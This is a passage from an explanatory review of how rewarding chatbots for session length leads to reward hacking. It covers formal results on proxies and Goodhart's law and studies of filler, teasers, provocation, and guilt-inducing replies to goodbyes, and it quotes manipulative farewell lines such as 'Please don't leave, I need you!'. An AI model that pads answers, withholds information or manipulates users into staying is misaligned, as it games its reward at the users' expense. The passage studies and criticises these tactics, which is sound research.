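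Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the content with the longest sessions can differ from the content that is best for users for only two reasons. Either the more engaging content is more moreish, or it holds the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. The second reason can apply without an impulsive self. In another form of the six-piece example, with h = 0 and W = 1, content with v = 4 and q = 0.5 gives two items and a utility of 6, while content with v = 2 and q = 0.8 gives five items and a utility of 5.

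By the same analysis, engagement is a reasonable guide when no content is very moreish and all items have roughly the same value. Chatbots can easily violate the second condition, because they can spread the same six documents over one response or six. The first condition may hold somewhat better for chatbots than for video. Typing a message takes more thought than letting the next clip play, which should give users more chances to reflect and leave.

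### How to read a long session

Because session length alone is ambiguous, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest combining it with a few surveys. If users rate each session afterwards, the developer can check whether longer sessions get higher ratings. In the model, satisfaction eventually rises with length if span exceeds moreishness (q > h) and falls if moreishness exceeds span. Ratings that rise at first and then decline suggest content that is valuable but hard to stop using.

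The decline may appear only in very long sessions, so a survey with a cut-off like Chai's 100 messages could miss it.

Another warning sign is that the number of users falls while sessions get longer among those who remain, since people with better things to do may have left. Developers can also ask users how long they wanted to stay and compare this with how long they stayed. In the model, the difference equals the h/(1 − h) items that the impulsive self added. Reducing this difference to zero would be a poor goal in itself, though, because it is also zero for people who never visit.

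Users may be able to correct the system by refusing to engage with tempting but less valuable content. Shirali calculated how far ahead they would have to think for this to be worthwhile. Suppose the content a user wants is worth 10 to them and the tempting content is worth 8. When other users' behaviour favours the tempting content, refusing it benefits only users who look more than 10/(10 − 8) = 5 interactions ahead. Users who don't look that far ahead engage with the tempting content.

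A button that signals disinterest and takes a little effort to press makes this easier. If the tempting content holds attention twice as long and pressing the button takes 1 unit of effort, the threshold in the example falls from 5 interactions to 3.5. Shirali assumes that users know what each kind of content is worth to them and that the system knows their strategies, so the numbers are best taken as an illustration.

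The amount of engagement a company would lose by serving users better depends on the product. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) modelled a recommender system and found a policy that greatly improved users' utility while reducing engagement only slightly. In the six-piece example with p = 0.9, giving the full answer at once instead of one piece per turn cuts session length by 79%. The results differ because a recommender can keep a user watching by replacing a dull item with a better one, whereas a visa applicant who has all six documents has no reason to stay.

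### Proxies that are safe to maximise are rare

A developer might hope to replace session length with a better proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out how much better it would need to be. They call a proxy hackable if a policy can improve on the proxy while getting worse by the true reward. Formally, where J is a policy's expected reward, there must be two policies A and B such that

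J_proxy(A) < J_proxy(B) and J_true(A) > J_true(B).

Suppose policy A gives all six pieces of an answer in one turn, policy B gives one piece per turn, and the true reward is the completion rate, the share of users who receive all six pieces. If users continue after each turn with probability 0.9, B's sessions are longer on average (4.69 turns against 1), but its completion rate is lower (59% against 100%). Session length is hackable if even one pair of policies like this exists, where the policy with longer sessions has the lower true reward.

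A proxy can leave things out and still be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. If its reward counts only two of them, no plan can score higher than another on the proxy while being worse overall. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms despite being worse overall, so the proxy is hackable. For a proxy like this to be unhackable, the things it leaves out must not together be worth more than any single thing it includes.

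That robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but most chatbots choose words by probability, and training can adjust those probabilities by tiny amounts. Skalse and colleagues proved that when policies can vary continuously like this, almost no proxy is unhackable. Unless the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same score, the proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

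The reasoning is easiest to follow for a chatbot that can pick a policy at random before each session. Suppose one policy is best on both the true reward and the proxy, and another is worst on both. By mixing the two, the chatbot can reach any average score in between. Now suppose a third policy scores the same on the true reward as a mix that uses the best policy in 30% of sessions, but the same on the proxy as a mix that uses it in 50%. A 40% mix would then beat the third policy on the true reward and lose to it on the proxy, which is what "hackable" means. To avoid this, every policy must match the same mix on both measures, so both must rank the policies identically.

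Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't help, because they can still vary continuously. If the developer is instead choosing from a fixed, finite list, such as five finished chatbots, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward exists in nearly all cases. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected the conditions for this result, which fails if the policies' visit counts (how often each policy is expected to take each action in each situation) lie on a single line. With only two policies, for example, a proxy that separates them without reversing their order has to rank them exactly as the true reward does.

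The finite result guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but not that session length is one. In the six-piece example, ranking the three ways of answering by length exactly reverses their ranking by completion.

Skalse and colleagues described their own definition as arguably too strict. Under it, a proxy counts as hackable even if training would never find the harmful policy, so a hackable proxy may cause no trouble in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. Under that definition, a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, but the policy that maximises the proxy does worse than the reference policy.

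Session length also fails this more forgiving test, at least in the six-piece example. The reference here is the chatbot that gives two pieces per turn. At p = 0.9, session length and completion have a correlation of 0.94 across its sessions, because the users who stay longest are the ones who get all six pieces. But the policy that maximises length never gives the last piece, so completion falls from 81% to zero.

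### The user's time as the omitted good

A reward for session length does not account for what else the user could have done with the time. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this kind of omission. In the model, a person values several goods, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and a machine maximises a proxy that includes only some of the goods.

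"Consequences of Misaligned AI" (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves that if the machine's optimisation settles on a final state, every good the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. If any more of an omitted good were left, the machine could raise the proxy by trading a little of it for more of a good that counts. If turns count and the user's free time doesn't, a chatbot that could optimise perfectly would take all of the user's free time.

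Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledged that this alone doesn't prove the person ends up worse off, because the included goods might be worth the sacrifice. Diminishing returns make that less likely. Suppose someone has four free hours in an evening. Chatting for c hours is worth √c to them, and spending the rest on other things is worth 2√(4 − c). An evening without the chatbot is worth 4. The value peaks at 4.47 if they chat for 48 minutes, then falls to 2 if they chat all evening.

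"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a recommender system rewarded for advertising revenue (measured by watch time or clicks) and the quality of engagement, but not for the diversity of content or the wellbeing of the community. Overall utility improves at first, levels off and then drops. The paper proves that, under fairly general conditions, the eventual loss can be arbitrarily large if some omitted good can fall far enough. Broadly, the conditions require that pushing too far in any direction becomes impossible or undesirable.

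The length of a user's evening limits the loss from a single session. The loss can be greater when sessions cut into sleep or work, though a cap on sessions like XiaoIce's can limit it. The theorem also assumes that the machine never stops optimising, whereas a method such as best-of-4 may stop while users still benefit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that people could keep benefiting if the machine left the goods omitted from the proxy unchanged, or if someone regularly revised the proxy.

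### Four ways the link breaks

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimising a measure can break its connection with the goal. All four can affect session length, and they call for different precautions.

**Regressional** failure comes from noise. Session length depends partly on the quality of the conversation and partly on unrelated factors, such as how much free time the user has. Selecting the longest sessions therefore favours users with more free time as well as better conversations. If quality and noise are both normally distributed and contribute equally to the variation in length, then in a session ten turns longer than the mean, only five of the extra turns are, on average, due to quality.

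Selecting for a high score on an inexact measure also selects for the measure's error, a problem called regressional Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest kind of Goodhart problem to beat. Both can be true, because a developer who knows how noisy session length is can lower their estimate of how good the longest session was, but that session still may not be the best one.

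The damage also depends on how extreme the noise can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) found only a weak effect for normally distributed noise. But if very large errors are common enough, and more common than equally large differences in the goal, a higher score predicts a worse result among the highest-scoring cases. Chai's conversation lengths have a long tail, but it is unknown whether the longest ones reflect extreme enjoyment or something else.

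**Extremal** failure occurs when optimisation pushes the measure outside the range in which anyone has checked it. In the Alexa Prize, longer conversations tended to get better ratings, but most of the early conversations were over within two minutes. A bot that keeps people talking for three minutes instead of one is probably better company, but it doesn't follow that three hours are better than one. In the example of the four-hour evening, a developer with data from only the first half hour would find that every extra minute helped.

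**Causal** failure happens when a developer changes a measure without changing whatever made it a good sign. For example, session length and completion have a correlation of 0.94 because users who are willing to stay have longer sessions and get all six pieces. A developer who saw this correlation might reasonably train the chatbot to produce longer sessions. But if the chatbot did so by giving one piece per turn instead of two, completion would fall from 81% to 59%. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of how far developers can push a reward model before quality suffers, describes the same problem with long answers. Longer answers may tend to be better because they are more informative, but selecting for length can add words without adding information.

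**Adversarial** failure involves someone else with their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story of officials in colonial India who paid a reward for dead cobras, which supposedly led people to breed the snakes. A chatbot platform could create a similar incentive by ranking user-made characters by average session length. Creators who wanted more attention could write characters that never quite get to the point. Average session length would rise across the platform, and the top-ranked characters would come from the creators who best exploited the ranking.

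## Padding, extra questions and withheld answers

A chatbot can put off getting to the point in several ways, and most of them look harmless in a single reply. Take the visa applicant who needs six documents. The chatbot could lengthen the session like this:

| Form of filler | What the chatbot does | Why the session gets longer |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | Restates the question, praises it and puts the list in the fifth paragraph | The reply takes longer to read, and the user may miss the list and ask again |
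| Needless question | Asks what the user hopes to see on the trip, which doesn't affect the list | People tend to answer questions |
| Repeated offer | Ends successive replies by offering a checklist, a timeline and a packing list | Accepting takes one word |
| Split answer | Names two documents and waits | The user has to ask for the rest |
| Teaser | Mentions that applicants often forget one document, without naming it | The user has to ask which one |

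Padding mainly adds reading time. At 240 words a minute, a 60-word list takes 15 seconds to read, while a 360-word reply containing the same list takes 90 seconds. A developer would see a sixfold increase if they measured sessions in minutes, but no change if they counted turns, unless the user had to ask again.

Teasers add turns with little downside for the chatbot. When a chatbot splits an answer, some users leave without all of it, as in the six-piece example, but a teaser can follow a complete answer. The chatbot can list all six documents and then mention that a common mistake gets many applications rejected, without saying what it is. The user has what they asked for and still has a reason to send another message.

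### Selecting responses that get a reply

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tested what happens when a chatbot favours responses that keep people talking. They used public logs from BlenderBot, a social chatbot from Meta. The logs cover August 2022 to January 2023 and contain 3.1 million chatbot responses and as many user messages.

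The researchers labelled each response according to what the user did next. The "replied" label was 1 if the user sent another message and 0 otherwise. Other labels depended on what that message contained, such as whether it had at least 20 words or sounded joyful. The researchers trained a classifier to predict each label from the response and the preceding conversation. They then used it to choose the best of 20 candidate responses from BlenderBot (best-of-N sampling).

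Picking the best of 20 drafts selects more strongly than Chai's usual best-of-4. The top scorer among four random drafts ranks, on average, at the 80th percentile of what the chatbot might have written, while the top scorer among 20 ranks at the 95th.

Pang and colleagues also tried to predict how many more messages the user would send, which is closer to session length, but they couldn't train an effective classifier. "Replied" is therefore the closest the experiment comes to rewarding length.

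Paid raters compared each selected response with one from the ordinary chatbot. The preference score is the percentage of comparisons the new response won minus the percentage it lost, with five raters voting on each. Separately, GPT-3.5 checked responses for several behaviours, and its answers matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time. The behaviour columns give percentages of responses:

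| What the classifier selected for | Preference score | Seeks information | Off-topic | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary chatbot) | – | 32.5 | 11.5 | 17.0 | 9.0 |
| Nothing (most probable of 20 drafts) | +3.0 | 43.0 | 13.5 | 16.0 | 7.0 |
| User replied | −1.0 | 47.5 | 16.0 | 24.5 | 12.5 |
| User wrote 5 or more words | +5.0 | 56.0 | 13.0 | 19.0 | 9.5 |
| User wrote 20 or more words | +12.0 | 46.0 | 15.0 | 17.0 | 12.5 |
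| 5 or more words, not negative | +8.5 | 60.0 | 14.5 | 13.0 | 6.0 |
| 5 or more words, joyful | +9.5 | 49.0 | 12.0 | 8.5 | 6.0 |

Choosing responses to get more replies made the chatbot ask more questions, go off topic more often, and give more controversial and unfriendly responses. Raters didn't like the results any better than before.

The increase in questions is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because most of it also appeared in a control. In this control, shown in the table's second row, the researchers picked the draft to which BlenderBot assigned the highest probability, without using any information about users. This raised the share of information-seeking responses from 32.5% to 43%, and selecting for replies added only another 4.5 points.

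All the percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 responses per system. With samples that small, chance would produce a 4.5-point gap more than one time in three. The gap in controversial responses between the control and "replied" is 8.5 points, which chance would produce about one time in thirty. So the evidence that selecting for replies leads to provocation is stronger than the evidence that it leads to needless questions.

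The extra questions were also mostly relevant. About 9% of the ordinary chatbot's information-seeking responses were off-topic, compared with 11% when the classifier selected for "replied" and 14% when it selected for messages of at least five words. Pang and colleagues suggested that the chatbot might be asking slightly irrelevant questions to keep people engaged.

The new versions were not put online, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of these responses would have lengthened a real session. Chai's tests measured the effect on real sessions but didn't examine what the selected responses contained. Together, the results make it plausible, but don't show, that filler can lengthen sessions.

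### Why long messages were a better signal

The "replied" label is the same whether a user writes "what?" or a paragraph about their weekend. A system can draw a reply by asking a question or by insulting the user.

A 20-word message takes some effort, and users can write less without leaving. The label can therefore distinguish a response that got a brief, indifferent reply from one that got a detailed reply, even in the middle of a session. This probably explains much of the difference between the 12-point gain from selecting for long messages and the 1-point loss from selecting for any reply.

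Long messages are still an imperfect sign of enjoyment. Pang and colleagues acknowledged that a long message may be a tirade. Selecting for 20 words made unfriendly responses as common as selecting for replies did. When the classifier instead selected for joyful messages of at least five words, controversial responses fell to half the ordinary chatbot's rate, and the preference score was still +9.5.

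The threshold also seems to matter. An ordinary answer such as "I went to the beach yesterday", which has six words, passes a five-word threshold. Selecting for five words produced more questions than selecting for 20, and its 5-point gain in preference was not statistically significant. A threshold that users can pass easily may allow more filler, although this comparison involves only two thresholds.

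### Padding that users don't notice

If people noticed filler and disliked it, complaints and low ratings would discourage it. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied how well people recognise manipulative behaviour in chatbots. They called this behaviour "dark patterns", a term first used for website designs that trick or pressure people into doing things they otherwise wouldn't. One of their five categories covers responses that steer people towards longer, repeated or unintended interaction.

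The researchers showed 34 participants eleven scenarios, each with two replies, one with a dark pattern and one without. Participants said which reply they preferred, whether anything seemed manipulative, how it made them feel, and who was responsible.

Users readily spotted invasions of privacy, overconfidence and unsupported agreement, and also noticed behaviour that interfered with their goals. But they often missed verbosity, flattery and politeness, or thought them normal for a chatbot. This was especially common among people who were focused on a task, or who relied on the AI and doubted their own judgement.

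Participants could compare replies with a neutral one, which users of a real chatbot can't do. But they were judging invented scenarios, so padding didn't delay anything they needed. The study is too small to show how often people miss padding in everyday use, but it shows that padding can go unnoticed even when people are looking for manipulation.

Most participants resisted patterns they saw as deceptive, but some accepted or preferred a pattern even after recognising it, when they found it comforting, convenient or entertaining. Some people may open an app for the same chatty replies that waste other people's time.

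Shi and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on website design, in which subtle dark patterns more than doubled the number of people who signed up for a dubious service, while aggressive ones provoked a backlash. If chatbots work similarly, developers are more likely to hear about a chatbot that refuses to say goodbye than about one that adds an unnecessary paragraph to every reply. Satisfaction surveys may also miss the extra paragraph, unless it makes users enjoy the session less even though they don't know why.

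### Engagement hooks in current models

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 language models for nine social behaviours, including the use of engagement hooks. It defines a hook as any tactic that prolongs a conversation, brings the user back or makes them emotionally dependent when the user hasn't asked for this. The behaviour doesn't count if the user requested a chatty companion.

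Their scoring guide lists eight kinds of hook. Three resemble the filler described above: cliffhangers that withhold information the model could give at once, unfinished topics saved for next time, and invitations to try something and report back. The rest are mostly emotional, such as making the user feel guilty for being away. The guide also counts "Feel free to reach out anytime" as a hook, though many people would consider it ordinary politeness. It doesn't include long-windedness or ordinary follow-up questions, so the hook rate doesn't measure filler in general.

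The test messages in Huang, Zhu and colleagues' *Eudaimonia* came from WildChat, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to share in exchange for free access. Filters found about 561,000 casual English conversations, and successively stronger models searched these for responses that broke one of the benchmark's rules. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 322 opening messages, to which they added 647 rewritten ones. They then had three older models answer each message to see which rules it could lead a model to break. This produced 3,147 checks, of which about 510 concerned hooks. The benchmark's website lists 228 hook checks from unaltered messages.

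Each model answered every message once, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the answers. It found hooks in 49.3% of the responses it checked for them. Grok 4.7 had the lowest hook rate, more than 50 percentage points below the highest. Claude Opus 4.6's own rate was 36.3%, which fell to 34.1% when it had a large reasoning budget.

The researchers chose messages that had already caused trouble, so these rates don't reflect everyday use. The models also had no system prompt, the developer's instructions that usually shape how a finished product behaves. But rewriting messages doesn't seem to have inflated the hook rate, since the rewritten messages drew no more hooks than the unaltered ones.

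The results depended heavily on the judge. GPT-5.4 found hooks in 79.3% of the same responses. In a small check, its verdicts on hooks matched people's only 57.5% of the time, compared with 82.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Two people judging the same response agreed 95% of the time, so hooks seem easier for people to identify than for models. Slightly rewording the user's message also changed the verdict in 14 of 36 comparisons, more often than for any other behaviour, though some of this may be random variation between responses.

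Model rankings were much more stable. Here are overall results for a selection of models, covering all nine behaviours rather than hooks alone. A second test used real conversations of two to five turns, and counted a rule as broken if any of the model's replies broke it:

| Model | Opening reply: checks failed | Several turns: checks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 13.8% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 19.2% | 24.0% |
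| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 27.2% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 28.6% | 42.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 30.7% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 33.6% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 39.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 54.9% | 68.5% |

Newer models generally did better, and the lowest failure rate roughly halved within five months. The most capable models did not always do best. Grok 4.7 did better than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, although it scored below both on a general index of ability.

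The longer conversations also suggest that hooks are more of a problem later in a conversation. To build this test, Huang and colleagues looked for real conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply broke no rules but a later one did. They confirmed 273 violations, of which 126 were engagement hooks and 67 were flattery, the next most common type. A benchmark that tests only opening replies would miss many such violations.

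### Where the habits come from

None of this shows that training on engagement caused the hooks in current assistants. Huang and colleagues measured only what the models wrote. Shi and colleagues point out that it is often unclear whether a company designed a dark pattern or it emerged from training. Pang and colleagues come closest to showing a cause, but only for an older chatbot and a selection method they built themselves.

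Their control also shows that a chatbot can ask more questions without any reward for engagement, presumably because questions are common in the conversations BlenderBot learned from. Developers can also tell a chatbot to ask questions, as Peng and colleagues did by prompting theirs to include specific ones.

Another likely source is training on people's preferences, in which raters compare two responses and a reward model learns from their choices. Suppose both responses list the six visa documents, but one adds travel tips and a cheerful offer to help with the form. A rater may choose that one because it looks more thorough and because the rater, unlike a visa applicant, isn't inconvenienced by the extra text. A reward model trained on many such choices could learn to favour length and eagerness even if nobody measured session length.

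Huang and colleagues similarly argue that users reliably give positive feedback to emotion, flattery and claims of special understanding, so models trained on preferences can learn to produce them. Pang and colleagues' raters were more discerning about provocation, since they didn't prefer the responses selected to get replies. But they didn't object to questions, and the version that asked the most questions had a preference score of +8.5.

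Preference raters usually judge one response at a time, so they don't see how repetitive a habit becomes over a conversation. An offer of further help may be welcome once but tiresome by the fifth reply. In Jaques and colleagues' study, raters who chatted with the bots over several turns gave very low scores to the one that asked a question every time.

Some follow-up questions have a more direct commercial purpose. Shi and colleagues mention press reports that conversational search services were testing "sponsored follow-up questions" as advertisements. A company that earns money when users tap these questions has a reason to show them even if they don't lengthen the session.

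Companies also have reasons to remove filler. In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (3 March 2026), OpenAI said that an update to ChatGPT's most-used model would reduce unnecessary caveats, dead ends and overly declarative phrasing, and attributed the changes to user feedback. Cutting caveats shortens replies, so here users' complaints worked against padding. Reducing dead ends is harder to interpret. It helps someone who would otherwise get a needless refusal, but a developer who regards every finished answer as a dead end would have a reason to add a prompt to continue.

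### When a question is worth a turn

Many follow-up questions help the user, and some make sessions shorter. In the original visa example, the system could have first asked whether the user meant a visa or a passport, then given the right answer on the second turn instead of the twelfth.

A simple calculation shows when to ask. Suppose the system's best guess at what the user means is right with probability c. A clarifying question costs the user one extra turn. A wrong guess costs them L, measured in the same units, which includes the turn needed to correct it and any trouble the wrong answer causes. Asking is better when

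(1 − c) × L > 1.

If the system is 60% sure, it should ask only when a wrong guess would be worse for the user than 2.5 extra turns. At 95%, that threshold rises to 20 turns. A list of documents for the wrong visa could easily be that bad if the user doesn't notice until they reach the consulate, but a wrong film recommendation wouldn't be.

Now suppose the reward is session length. A user who needs a second turn stays for it with probability s, and the system always gets the answer right by then. Asking a question first gives an expected length of 1 + s turns, while guessing gives 1 + (1 − c)s, where c is the probability that the guess is right. Asking therefore adds cs turns. With s = 0.9, that is 0.54 turns when the system is 60% sure of its guess and 0.86 when it is 95% sure.

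When a system is rewarded for session length, it gains most from asking a question when it already knows what the user wants. The reward doesn't account for the harm of a wrong answer. If skipping a clarifying question would lead to eleven turns of misunderstanding, skipping it earns more reward. A chatbot trained this way could ask too many questions and still fail to ask the ones that would prevent misunderstandings.

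The calculation leaves out the useful option of answering the most likely version of the question and stating the assumption. A reply such as "For a tourist visa, you need these six documents" gives most users what they want immediately and lets the others correct the assumption. This works less well when the possible answers are long or when acting on the wrong one is dangerous.

Social conversation needs a different standard, because a question about someone's day isn't meant to resolve an ambiguity. Pang and colleagues' preference scores suggest that people often like such questions. The questions are more likely to be filler when the chatbot ignores the answers or asks about something the user has already mentioned.

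### Would the user have wanted it a turn earlier?

If a chatbot provides something that the user would have wanted in the previous turn, and that it could have provided then, the extra turn is probably filler that served to lengthen the session rather than help the user.

Split answers and teasers usually fail this test. Someone who asked for six documents wanted all six at once, and would rather have been told which one people often forget than given a hint that it exists. A necessary clarifying question passes, because the chatbot didn't yet know enough to give the right answer. Padding needs a slightly different test, because the user may not have wanted it in any turn.

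Whether a chatbot should include extra material, offer it or leave it out depends on how many users want it. Suppose replying to an offer and waiting for the result takes a user four times as much effort as skipping an unwanted paragraph. Including the material straight away is then better on average if more than one user in five wants it. If almost nobody does, the chatbot should leave out the offer too. An offer makes most sense when the extra material is long, such as a whole cover letter, because skipping it would take more than a moment.

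Some content works better when it comes later, such as the next step of a recipe or the end of a ghost story. Maths tutoring is a harder case, because a student may want the answer immediately but learn more from a hint. The test then has to depend on what the student would want on reflection, which a chat log can't show.

Developers can still test many cases directly. They can randomly give some users the combined answer and others the usual series of replies, then compare how many in each group get what they came for and how satisfied they are. If the combined answer does at least as well in fewer turns, the extra turns were filler.

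## Provocation, attachment and delayed goodbyes

Filler can lengthen sessions only up to a point, because bored users leave. But a reward for session length also favours anything else that makes users less likely to leave. If a user has a 10% chance of leaving after each turn, sessions average ten turns. Cutting that chance to 5% raises the average to twenty. The reward is the same whether the chatbot does this by telling a better story, starting an argument, declaring its love or making the user feel guilty about leaving.

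Pang and colleagues saw a mild version of this in BlenderBot, which became more controversial and unfriendly when they selected responses that were likely to get a reply. Drama may also be harder to catch than padding, because a jealous outburst can be coherent, specific and responsive to what the user just wrote, all of which raters look for. The user may even want it, for example if they opened a role-playing app to talk to a possessive vampire. When the user says goodbye, it is easier to tell drama they want from drama that only prolongs the session.

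### Replies to goodbyes

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets, and in more than half of some of the longest ones. A system rewarded for length can gain a lot by delaying these exits. Under Chai's labelling rule with K = 2, "Goodbye, take care" gets a 0 if the user then leaves, while a reply that draws two more messages gets a 1.

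The researchers audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot, and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers checked 200 replies from each app for emotional manipulation. PolyBuzz's chatbots used it in 59% of replies, Talkie's in 57%, Replika's in 31%, Character.ai's in 26.5% and Chai's in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never used it. The headline average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31.2%.

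The audit doesn't show that training on session length caused any of this. Chai had published a method for selecting responses that lengthen conversations, yet it had the lowest rate of manipulation among the five apps that used it. The researchers talked to popular characters on several apps, and some of these may have been designed to be clingy. De Freitas and colleagues say it is unknown whether the behaviour comes from optimisation, developers' instructions or a side effect of fine-tuning.

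In an experiment testing whether the tactics work, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie, then sent a farewell and got one of six scripted replies. They could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange containing one of the replies and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

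| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 | 45.6 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 | 43.0 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 | 73.8 |
| Demands an answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 | 60.2 |
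| "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 | 47.9 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 | 70.0 |

(The audit also found a few chatbots that ignored the farewell altogether, which the experiments didn't test. Some replies used more than one tactic.)

All five tactics kept people chatting longer. The most effective was a teaser, which raised the number of further messages by about 14 times the control group's figure. That multiple is large partly because participants who had just finished a compulsory chat hardly ever stayed after a neutral goodbye. In absolute terms, the teaser added a little over three messages and 82 seconds. But many of Chai's conversations were so short that three more messages would be a substantial increase from a single sentence.

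Statistical analysis linked the extra messages to curiosity and anger, but not to enjoyment or guilt. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. Participants restated their wish to leave in 75.4% of them and were polite in 42.8%. One participant offered to come back after eight that evening when the chatbot role-played grabbing their arm. An objective based on turn count would reward the chatbot for all of these messages.

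Another experiment with 1,160 people compared the teaser with a neutral goodbye after five or fifteen minutes of conversation. The teaser worked as well after five minutes as after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to need an established relationship. It raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment about the same.

Backlash could make the cruder tactics unprofitable. The arm-grabbing reply raised people's intention to quit by 28 points and their intention to criticise the app to others by 32, and made them more inclined to think the company deserved to be sued. The plea not to leave had similar effects. But the teaser had no significant effect on any of these measures, even though people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. These were stated intentions about an invented company, and repeated teasers might well become tiresome. Even so, a company that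 compared session lengths and complaints would find that the teaser produced the largest gain in session length with no apparent increase in complaints.

Some users of general-purpose assistants describe similar trouble ending a conversation. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people in the United States who regularly used such assistants for emotional support. One said that the chatbot "won't let you have the last word". Another told it to stop asking questions, and it still replied, saying that it wouldn't bother them. A participant who had built a romantic companion noticed "a little bit of withdrawal" after cutting back from sessions of several hours.

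The participants also valued the chatbots because they were cheap, always available and non-judgmental. Several had lost access to therapy or couldn't afford it. Vecchione and colleagues say the chatbots were hard to leave because commercial systems are optimised for engagement. Their interviews are good evidence of how the conversations felt, but can't show how the companies trained the models.

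### Romance and claims of sentience

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied much longer conversations, using logs from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from using chatbots, some of them through a support group. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The researchers defined 28 kinds of message, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and used a Gemini model to label the messages.

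Messages expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. When the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer. (The paper's text reads "more than 50% as long", but the positive coefficient shows that "longer" is correct.) Messages that flattered the user by giving them or their ideas grand significance also predicted longer conversations. The chatbots sent such messages 37.5% of the time.

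The figures come from a separate regression for each kind of message:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × label + β₂ × fraction completed + error

The label is 1 if the message is of that kind and 0 otherwise. The fraction completed is the message's relative position in the conversation, so a message halfway through has a value of 0.5. Because the outcome is a logarithm, e^β₁ is the ratio of the expected remaining length with the label to the expected remaining length without it. A β₁ of 0.69 means the remaining conversation is expected to be twice as long with the label, and 0.41 means 50% longer.

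Controlling for relative position limits what the regression can show, though the control seems sensible because fewer messages remain near the end of any conversation. Halfway through a conversation, 10 messages remain if the total is 20, and 100 remain if the total is 200. At any given relative position, the number of messages remaining depends only on the conversation's total length. The regression therefore shows mainly that romantic messages are more common in long conversations.

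That could be because romance keeps people talking, because it takes a long time to develop, or because the people who have romantic conversations also have longer conversations in general. Among participants who shared at least 50 conversations, median conversation length ranged from 6 to 196 messages. Moore and colleagues clustered their standard errors by participant, which adjusts the margin of error for the similarity between one person's messages but doesn't remove differences between people from the estimate itself. Comparing conversations by the same person that had each reached, say, message 30 would be more informative.

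The order of messages partly indicates who influences whom. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim sentience. The chatbots readily returned users' affection, but this doesn't show who started the romance or whether the conversation would have ended sooner without it. The researchers acknowledge that their results are correlations, yet they conclude that relational themes "promoted" extremely long conversations, a causal claim that the regression can't support.

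The sample also limits the result. Everyone in it had reported harm, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no signs of delusion. There was no comparison group of ordinary users, for whom a flirtatious message might predict nothing. The labelling is a smaller concern. In a check of 20 messages per label, the Gemini model's labels matched the human majority on 19 for romantic interest from the chatbot and 19 for claims of sentience, but matched much less often for some other labels.

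It is also unclear from the logs what the models had learned to maximise. Most of the messages that could be traced to a particular model involved GPT-4o, and AI companies often say that they don't optimise for time spent. The study is still important for session length in a more limited way, because a reward model trained on logs like these could learn to associate romance and claims of sentience with long conversations to follow, and score them highly whether or not they were the cause.

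### Learning which users to manipulate

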